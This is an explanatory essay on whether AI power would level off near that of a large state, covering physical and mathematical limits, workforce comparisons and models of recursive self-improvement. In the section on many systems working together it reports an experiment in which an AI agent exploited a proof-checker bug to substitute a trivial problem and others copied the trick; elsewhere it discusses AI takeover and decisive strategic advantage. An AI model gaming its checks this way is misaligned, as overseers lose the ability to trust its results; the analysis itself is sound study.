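# Will AI stop at roughly the power of a nation state, or keep rising beyond it?

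## What it would mean for AI to match or exceed the power of a state

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise need human thought. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build systems that match people at most such tasks, and then surpass them. The power of these systems might level off once they can do roughly what a large country such as the United States or China can do, or it might keep rising until no country could match it. According to *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, the study of AI beyond human level is moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance.

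Whether AI stops at roughly the power of a state matters because states already coexist through law, deterrence (the threat of retaliation) and alliances, all of which require someone able to punish an offender. An AI system as powerful as one large country, or a company or government controlling one, would still face several rivals of similar power, so these tools might be enough. An actor more powerful than all its rivals combined would have much less to fear from them.

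The tools could also fail earlier. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that the international security system assumes humans control the most dangerous weapons, and that autonomous AI would break this assumption. Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, worries more about who is in control than about how much power they have, so his objection also applies to an AI with the power of a state, and perhaps to one with much less.

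### Capability and power

Capability is what an AI system, or a group of AI systems working together, can do when given a task. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes against resistance. It requires resources, access and allies as well as capability, so a brilliant engineer in a prison cell has hardly any power.

In 2026, a US government order to an AI company was enough to take a model out of use despite its formidable capability. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos, a model from Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The government later used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and from Fable 5, its scaled-back public version, and Anthropic had to disable both.

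*AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* argues that people who work on AI often picture a contest between AI companies and treat governments as background. But a company that wanted to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would have to gain control of every government on Earth, and governments would resist. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, rates the companies' chances higher and thinks a firm with a few months' lead might come to threaten even the US military.

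### Three ways for the rise to end

In a *technical stop*, AI itself stops improving. It might reach a physical limit, as electric heaters have. They already turn practically all of their electricity into heat, so a better heating element would not warm a room with less electricity. AI might also run short of chips, energy or data, with no way around the shortage.

AI capability could keep rising even if the best model stopped improving, because capability includes what groups of systems can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. Users could then run far more copies of the same model, and a large group may be able to do what a single copy cannot.

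In a *practical stop*, AI keeps improving but gains little further power because something other than its ability limits what it can do. For example, an AI might design a medicine in an afternoon but then have to wait years for the results of clinical trials.

In an *imposed stop*, people halt AI's improvement even though it could continue, just as the law requires speed limiters on lorries whose engines could go faster. Miotti's treaty would impose such a stop. Its members would ban the most advanced AI at home and use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build it elsewhere.

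These three kinds of stop could look alike from the outside for years, but some would last longer than others. A physical limit is permanent and applies to every laboratory and government. A practical stop could end if, say, robots made experiments faster. An imposed stop lasts as long as people enforce it.

### What a state's power consists of

A large state has researchers, who produce new knowledge and technology, and an economy that pays for everything else. It has armed forces and intelligence services. It also has legal authority, the recognised right to tax, license, conscript and forbid.

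Good statistics exist for some of this. The *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*, from the country's National Bureau of Statistics, puts China's population at 1.405 billion at the end of 2025 and its gross national income for the year at 139.4 trillion yuan. China spent $1.028 trillion on research and development in 2024 and the United States spent $1.009 trillion, according to internationally adjusted OECD figures reported by the Association of American Universities.

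The remaining parts are harder to measure. Intelligence services keep much of their reach secret, and legal authority has no unit. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even while US forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran. Comparing budgets or staff would not have shown that the Pentagon could do this to the company.

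State-level power means power comparable to that of one large country across research, industry, intelligence and force. Any single number that combines these depends on how they are weighted. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the number of researchers 0.44% of the total weight in its index of countries' power (*Human resources in R&D*, 2026). Someone who expects research to drive economic and military strength in an age of AI would give it far more. The parts also can't substitute for one another, at least in the short run, so an AI that surpassed every country in science but controlled no factories or weapons would not have state-level power.

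### From one person to all states together

A rough ladder helps with the comparisons. Its rungs are one person, a firm, one state, and all states together.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is the lowest level. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system about as capable as the median human at most cognitive tasks. Its abilities would be uneven, since current models already exceed humans in many respects and the first AGI would too. Many copies working together could also reach a higher level than one copy alone.

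The meaning of *superintelligence* is less settled. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, requiring AI to outperform large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of experts who work together on a single problem for ten years, using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, and would be about ten times faster. (The date matters because, with later technology, the humans might win by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.) Genewein and colleagues compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, so their minimum for superintelligence is at the level of a firm, below that of a state. They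 add that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, because physical and mathematical limits constrain any intelligence.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* that Amodei gives the country 50 million inhabitants and says it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

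The highest level of power is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [their holder] to achieve complete world domination". The essay *Will there be an AI hegemon?* describes much the same position, in which no rival or coalition of rivals can effectively constrain an actor.

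One way to compare AI with a state is by number of researchers, since statisticians count them and AI could take over much of their work directly. China had 7.95 million full-time research and development staff in 2025, including technicians and support staff, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026). About 42% of such staff are researchers, according to OECD (2026) figures, which makes about 3.3 million. The world had 1,352 researchers per million people in 2021, according to a summary of UN data in Medipol University's *Goal 9 • Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure*. For a population of 7.9 billion, that comes to about 10.7 million.

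| Workforce | Researchers, or equivalent | Relative to China | Relative to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, taking 30,000 experts | 300,000 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| China's researchers | 3.3 million | 1 | 0.3 |
| The world's researchers | 10.7 million | 3.2 | 1 |
| The "country of geniuses" of Amodei, at human speed | 50 million | 15 | 4.7 |
| The same country at ten times human speed | 500 million | 150 | 47 |

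The top row follows from the definition, because 30,000 experts working for ten years put in 300,000 years of work, and the superintelligence does the equivalent in one year. The world total is probably too low by now. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) reports that global research spending grew, after inflation, by 4.7% in 2022 and 4.2% in 2023, and the number of researchers has presumably grown too. China's share of the world's researchers may therefore be somewhat below the 31% that these figures imply.

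A bigger weakness is that the table compares amounts of work and leaves out results. It may understate AI, because thousands of ordinary researchers might never solve a problem that one exceptional mind could. It may also overstate AI, because copies of one model could keep having the same ideas, and Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world may hold his geniuses back. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a survey of the current debate, Smith (2026) reports the futurist Ramez Naam's argument that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

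Even so, the top two rungs of the ladder are close together. China's research workforce is more than three million times the size of a single researcher, but the world's is only about three times the size of China's. The ratio for economic output is similar, since Forethought puts the United States at about a quarter of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, grows about tenfold a year. If an AI workforce grew at that rate, it would go from the size of China's research workforce to the size of the world's in roughly six months. It would be a coincidence for growth to stop within so narrow a gap, unless something about states themselves stopped it.

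### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described what people now call an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves itself faster as it gets smarter. He compared the machine with individuals, imagining that it would far surpass even the cleverest person. Twenty years later the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff added some mathematics and, according to Genewein and colleagues, was the first to discuss *hyperbolic growth* in machines that improve themselves. Exponential growth has a constant percentage growth rate, but in hyperbolic growth that rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so the curve theoretically reaches infinity at a finite date. Frictions normally slow real systems long before that and bend the curve into an S, though nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI.

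Writers such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil made that date famous as the "Singularity". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then turned attention from the machine's intelligence to the position of whoever had it first. The book used the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to compare that party's power with the rest of the world's, whereas earlier discussion had compared the machine with a clever person.

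### Who has argued for a plateau

No prominent work appears to argue that AI will stop at the level of a state. The idea that it will stop near *human* level is more familiar, but Genewein and colleagues consider this unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because computers can copy a trained system exactly, run it faster and pass experience between copies. Each of these advantages grows with more computing power. *The Problem*, an essay that warns of superintelligence, similarly argues against a stop at the level of the best human scientists. Giving an AI ten times the computing power can be done by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of a human brain. Genewein and colleagues do accept that current methods may run into natural limits by the end of the decade, but they do not specify the level at which this technical stop would occur.

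The view that AI is a "normal technology", which Genewein and colleagues attribute to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, comes closer to implying that AI's power would stop rising in practice. On this view, even AGI might have no larger effects than the internet or smartphones, and those effects might come slowly enough for societies to adapt. AI would then remain a tool of states and would be unlikely to rival them.

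Other sceptics mainly dispute the speed of progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (September 2026) argued that no such explosion is imminent. In Smith's summary of Naam's case, AI can automate only short pieces of AI research, each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, and further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith places on the same side, think progress has accelerated but that each further step costs more. If these sceptics are right, AI will take longer to reach the power of a state, but their arguments give no reason for it to stop there.

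The reason most closely tied to states is the balance of power. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* points out that even bitter rivals combine against a common threat if they have time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. Forethought adds *technological diffusion*, in which lagging countries keep up by copying what the leader had to discover. Either mechanism could keep any single actor's relative power near that of a large state, even as everyone's AI kept improving. But neither work predicts that outcome with any confidence. The first expects a fast transition to superintelligence to leave the United States dominant. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology.

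## Physical and mathematical limits on machine intelligence

AI would stop near the power of a state for technical reasons only if some technical limit lay near that level. Physics limits how much computing anyone can do with a given amount of energy, and mathematics limits what any reasoner can work out. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) effective compute could grow before it reached the physical limits. The estimate leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

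| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | AI can learn far more efficiently than people do |
| Better chips | 6 | Chips approach the minimum energy that physics allows |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 | AI takes 10–30% of a vastly larger energy supply |
| More chips, powered from space | 9 more | Solar collectors capture all the sun's energy |

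The first three rows total 23 orders of magnitude, and all four total 32. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods. The chip figure is much firmer than the software figure because it starts from a law of physics, while the software figure depends on guesses about how well any system could learn.

### Better chips

Ordinary chips discard information. An AND gate takes in two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs a 0, the output doesn't show which of the other three combinations went in. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) uses this example to explain Landauer's 1961 principle that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Experimenters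 confirmed the limit in 2012, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021).

To turn this into a limit on AI chips, Forethought needs the number of erasures in one arithmetic operation. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them (16 bits) and puts out one (8 bits), so it loses at least 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10. The rest is division:

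- 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule
- 3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ operations per joule for chips in 2025 = 3 × 10⁶, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude

The starting figure of 10¹³ operations per joule still roughly holds. The chip speeds and power needs in Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* imply about 5 × 10¹² operations per joule for a full rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 1.1 × 10¹³ for its successor, Rubin. Both figures are for 4-bit operations, which use less energy than 8-bit ones.

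Real chips would probably stop short of Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that storing a bit reliably probably takes ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy. That alone would cut Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude to about 5. They also calculate that CMOS, the standard technology for today's processors, can become only about 200 times more energy-efficient than the chips of 2023. Much of this limit comes from the wires, because moving one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation. Larger gains would need a different kind of chip.

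Reversible computing is one possible way around Landauer's limit. It never erases information, so the inputs can always be recovered from the outputs. Quantum mechanics would still impose a limit, but *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) puts it at about 3 × 10³³ operations per joule, roughly thirteen orders of magnitude above Landauer's.

This room for improvement will not run out soon. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to *AI energy use*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years, and a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take more than 40.

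### Better software

Forethought estimates how much AI software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. It puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations, and projected that OpenAI would use 10²⁹ to train GPT-6. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, people would learn 100,000 times more efficiently, so better software could make AI learning at least that much more efficient.

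Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and they learn little from much of what they see and hear. Evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind search, under biological constraints that do not apply to computers. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The projection for GPT-6 was much too high because it assumed that training runs would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the historical growth at about a hundredfold per generation, and explains that GPT-5 broke the pattern because OpenAI had found that extra training in reasoning, after the main run, could give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the computing power in the main run.

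OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, these were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. By Nesov's figures, each can do at most about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and only with 4-bit numbers. Even running nonstop at that speed, 100,000 of them would take more than three years to do 10²⁹ operations.

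Nesov puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations and expects runs above 10²⁹ only in 2031. Data centre capacity supports this timeline. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. If each generation uses a hundred times as much compute as the last, a run of 10²⁹ operations is two generations after GPT-4 and equals about 10,000 GPT-4-sized runs, which would occupy that site for nearly four years.

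Using about 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁹ shrinks the gap to human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to 3, and lowers the midpoint of the software estimate from 12 to 10. Part of the difference is probably improvement that developers have already made, since the reasoning methods behind GPT-5 were a gain in software efficiency. The correction also depends on GPT-6 Astra being about as capable as a person. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has reached AGI, but if the model is less capable than that, more room for software improvement remains.

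The size of the training run matters less than how far machines can improve on the brain, an estimated 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. No experiment or physical law establishes that range, and the true figure could lie well outside it.

There is better evidence that the brain's advantage lies in how it learns. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, thirty years of learning use about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules. If the brain performs 10²⁴ operations in that time, it does about 5 × 10¹³ per joule, only five to ten times as many as the racks in Nesov's post. But that is about a thousand times fewer operations in total than the largest training runs use. Learning can therefore be much more efficient than it is in today's AI, at least for what people learn.

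### More chips

More chips need more energy. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these changes could increase the energy available to AI chips by a factor of about 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's output would add another factor of a billion.

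Most of this room for growth has little bearing on whether AI stops at the level of a state, because anyone who controlled 3,000 times as much energy as today's whole economy captures would already be far more powerful than any country. The room AI could use before then is mainly in software and better versions of existing chips, and amounts to about 12 orders of magnitude on the corrected figures.

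The world's research workforce is only about three times the size of China's, and nothing in these estimates indicates a limit on machine intelligence between the two.

### Limits on any intelligence

Physics and mathematics restrict more than computing power. Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would apply even to a superintelligence.

Some limits apply to the machine itself. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 chip, according to Ho and colleagues. The parts of a very large computer therefore spend many cycles waiting for signals from one another. Physics also limits how fast a computer can run and how much information can fit in a given space with a given amount of energy.

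Other limits come from the world the machine acts in. Events there happen in real time, so an AI that cannot simulate a living organism or an economy precisely enough has to wait and watch the real one. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite resources. An AI's knowledge would also be incomplete because its measurements have finite precision, which limits what it can predict or control.

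Mathematics adds two more limits. Some problems are so complex that solving them exactly would take an impractical number of steps. Provably perfect chess, for example, would require searching more positions than even a very advanced computer could examine. Other tasks are logically impossible. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually finish, and Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

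All of these limits apply to states too. No state can send a signal faster than light or compute what no program can. The limits can therefore hold AI to a state's level only in tasks where states already come close to the best possible performance.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives checkers as an example of a task with a limit on performance. Researchers have solved the game completely, so no amount of intelligence could improve on the best play. But few of the things that make a state powerful have a known best solution. Nobody has found the best possible aircraft, medicine or intelligence service, and a country benefits from improving on its rivals in any of these.

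Computationally hard problems may also limit AI less than they seem to. Chess engines play far better than any human without searching every position, because good approximations are enough to win. Often the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to find one and run it. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the theoretical limits do little to settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing.

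In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that humans are probably not near the limit of intelligence, but he sees little reason to think that the limit must be far above us. He suggests that complexity itself might limit intelligence, much as people seem able to maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. This is a good reason not to assume that intelligence can grow without limit, but Walsh identifies no such limit for machines. The limit on relationships also depends on the size of the primate brain, which does not restrict a computer.

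### AIXI, the theoretical maximum

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of what a perfect general intelligence would be. AIXI is an agent that acts in an unknown world and tries to collect as much reward as possible.

AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives simpler worlds more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a world halves that world's weight, so a world that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. After each observation, AIXI shifts weight towards the worlds that predicted what it saw. It chooses the action that would bring the most reward over time, averaged by weight across the worlds it hasn't ruled out. Sometimes the best action is an experiment, because learning which world it is in will help it get more reward later.

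No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI across all these worlds. Shane Legg and Hutter therefore used the same weighted average to define a universal intelligence score, on which AIXI achieves the maximum. The score is continuous, and the theory doesn't imply that progress must stop at the level of a person or a state.

No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it. These programs improve with more computing power, though the crudest do so extremely slowly. If a program tries every possible explanation, each extra bit in an explanation's length doubles the work. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* calculates that even the whole universe, searching this way without prior knowledge, could not have been sure of finding a law longer than about 400 bits, the length of fifty characters of plain text. A trillion times more computing power, equal to Forethought's entire software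 estimate, would extend such a search by 40 bits, or five characters.

Practical systems avoid this by learning where to look. Genewein and colleagues argue that today's approach, in which a model first learns to predict huge amounts of data and then learns to plan and act, can be seen as a rough approximation of AIXI. They find no theoretical barrier to extending it to superintelligence, though they consider the argument incomplete. AIXI also averages over every computable world, while a real AI only has to succeed in ours. In its original form, AIXI is not part of the world it reasons about, as any machine people could build would be. It shows that the upper bound on intelligence is very distant, but gives no practical way to approach it.

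### Many systems working together

Progress might end well below that bound for a single system. One reason is that current models may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts, because they learn mainly from human writing. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind calls this the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues doubt, for example, that a model trained only on science from before Newton could ever arrive at general relativity. AI has since helped to solve hard mathematical problems, including one about the equations of fluid flow, but humans had already posed those problems, so Lerchner's hypothesis remains open.

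Even if he is right, AI could exceed the power of a state. States consist of people, none of whom is much more intelligent than the best human experts. A powerful collective therefore needs many members and a way to organise them, but the members need not be superhuman.

Computers have large advantages over people in adding workers and sharing knowledge. Training a human expert takes decades, but a company could run twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Each copy starts with everything the original has learned. Identical copies can also share what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that experience makes to their internal settings, whereas people have to explain things in words. The head of an AI organisation could, in some sense, talk to every member at once, and would need fewer layers of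 management.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might allow a thousand times more copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. Starting from 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed, this would give 30 million AIs at 120 times human speed. The workforce would grow from the equivalent of 900,000 people, about a quarter of China's research workforce, to the equivalent of 3.6 billion, more than 300 times the world's research workforce. A millionfold increase is six orders of magnitude, half as many as the corrected estimate leaves in software and existing chip technology.

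The number of copies is a poor guide to how well they would work together. Human groups do well partly because their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far copies of one model could achieve the same effect, even with different instructions. A million copies would also need working institutions, as a state does, because mistakes can spread between them as easily as knowledge. In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and many others soon copied the trick. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

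### From computing power to power

Effective compute can still grow so much that physical limits are very unlikely to stop AI near the level of a state. AI may still not get past that level, because more computing power may bring much smaller gains in capability. If each equal improvement takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, 12 orders of magnitude more compute would yield only 12 improvements. Genewein and colleagues cannot say whether capability will grow this slowly, in proportion to effective compute, or somewhere in between. They note that letting today's models think longer about a problem soon stops helping, so developers cannot put the extra computing power to use just by giving models more time to think.

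Greater capability may in turn add less power than expected. If the speed of experiments and construction limits progress, AI could in practice stop advancing far below the physical and mathematical limits.

People might also choose to stop short of the physical limits. Forethought's figures describe what physics would allow if someone paid for the data centres and power stations and governments permitted them. The limits are so remote that cost, politics and the pace of research are likely to matter long before Landauer's principle does.

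## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

How quickly AI approaches the limits set by physics depends partly on how much it speeds up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes *recursive self-improvement* as a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems. Such loops are common in technology. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example, and this has not caused an explosion. Whether AI would behave differently depends on how much each improvement adds to the next.

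### The basic equation

Let A be some measure of how capable AI is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for feedback of this kind:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the rate at which A improves. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly A affects further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, A still grows, but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises.

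The table shows how long A takes to grow from 1. In each case the initial growth rate is ln 2 a year, so A doubles every year when r is 1.

| Gain in A | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 6 years | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Thousandfold | 88 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| Millionfold | nearly 2,900 years | 20 years | 6.8 years |

The three cases look similar at first but later diverge by centuries. With r = 1.2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2kt)^5. This is hyperbolic growth, with a singularity after about 7.2 years, when the denominator reaches zero. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. The equation would stop fitting before then.

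One reason might be a ceiling on A. Subtracting a second term from the equation for exponential growth gives the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the second term is tiny and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. With a ceiling of 1,000 and the same initial pace as before, A is 31 after five years, compared with 32 if there were no ceiling. After ten years it is 506 instead of 1,024, and after fifteen years 970 instead of 32,768. Someone who could measure A only to within 5% would see no sign of the ceiling in the first five years. Fast growth today is therefore weak evidence about how far away a technical stop is.

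### Ideas that get harder to find

The exponent r has an interpretation in economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers making the same discoveries or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

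If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth slows. Jones attributed steady technological progress to continued growth in the number of researchers.

AI could supply that growth itself. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI researchers use computing power, and C is the amount of computing power they have. The AI workforce is then L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

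dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, this becomes the basic equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning each improvement adds enough research effort to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next one.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this difficulty in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), cites their finding that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The industry therefore needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip capacity every two years, the pace known as Moore's law.

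These figures still leave room for an intelligence explosion. Over those 43 years, chips went through about 21 doublings, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or only about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore supported roughly five doublings of the technology, which in Jones's model makes λ about five times β. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, their number and speed would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. This assumes that doubling the chips would have doubled the research done, and ignores the time needed to build factories.

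### Generation time

In the basic equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this results from the equation's form and need not be true of AI. If dA/dt = A × log A, for example, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number.

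A more important problem is that the equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to train each new model before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time one round of improvement takes the *generation time*. A finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, can't add up to infinity, so a true singularity would need infinitely many rounds in a finite period. The generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for them all to fit.

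In an example Solomonoff gave in 1985, AI does the research behind Moore's law, and each doubling of computing speed also doubles the AI's research speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if successive rounds of improvement took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity however much each round added.

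Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. It takes decades to design a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and months to design a better way to train models. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that directs its work, but that software is a small part of what makes it a good researcher, and the gains from rewriting it would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same.

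If generations have a minimum length, A can't become infinite in a finite time, but it could still grow extremely fast. Suppose each generation doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum, A becomes infinite after ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, A after ten years is about 8.6 billion times its starting value and doubles every month from then on. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year.

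### Ceilings and speed limits

Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would reach both a minimum generation time, which limits how fast A can rise, and a ceiling on A itself. In that case, human researchers would at first produce exponential growth. The growth rate would then climb as AI shortened the generation time. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, until A approached its ceiling and leveled off.

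An intelligence explosion might continue to the limit of intelligence itself, but it could also stall well below that. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network (the kind of program behind today's AI) may be far worse than the best possible program. Training data lacks much of what people know but never put into words. The AI that starts the process may also have a weakness it cannot overcome. Ord points out that different explosions might therefore end at different levels. If so, one laboratory's AI might keep improving past the level where another's, which started with a different design, had stalled.

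What A measures also matters. Researchers rate chess programs with Elo scores, which are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so progress that looks linear in Elo is exponential in the basic measure. Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If A is the average time a system works on a set of tasks before it makes a mistake, an infinite A just means that it never makes mistakes on those tasks. Ord warns that effective compute could have the same problem. Unlimited effective compute might still leave AI poor at tasks where no program can check how good the answer is.

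### Is the feedback strong enough today?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate from data the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI. They look for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI's own contribution speeds up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The input is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. A rise in efficiency affects the pace of further improvement in two ways. It makes the next idea harder or easier to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps more with research. The *total elasticity* is the sum of the two effects, and progress accelerates if it is greater than 1.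 In Jones's model with AI researchers, the total elasticity is r. Cunningham and colleagues let it change over time, so an acceleration can begin and later end.

To put numbers on the condition, they rewrite it as a product of three quantities that has to exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set this at 1.
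- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5, meaning that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** They have almost no direct evidence for this one, so they calculate how large it would need to be.

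One extra point on the index, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

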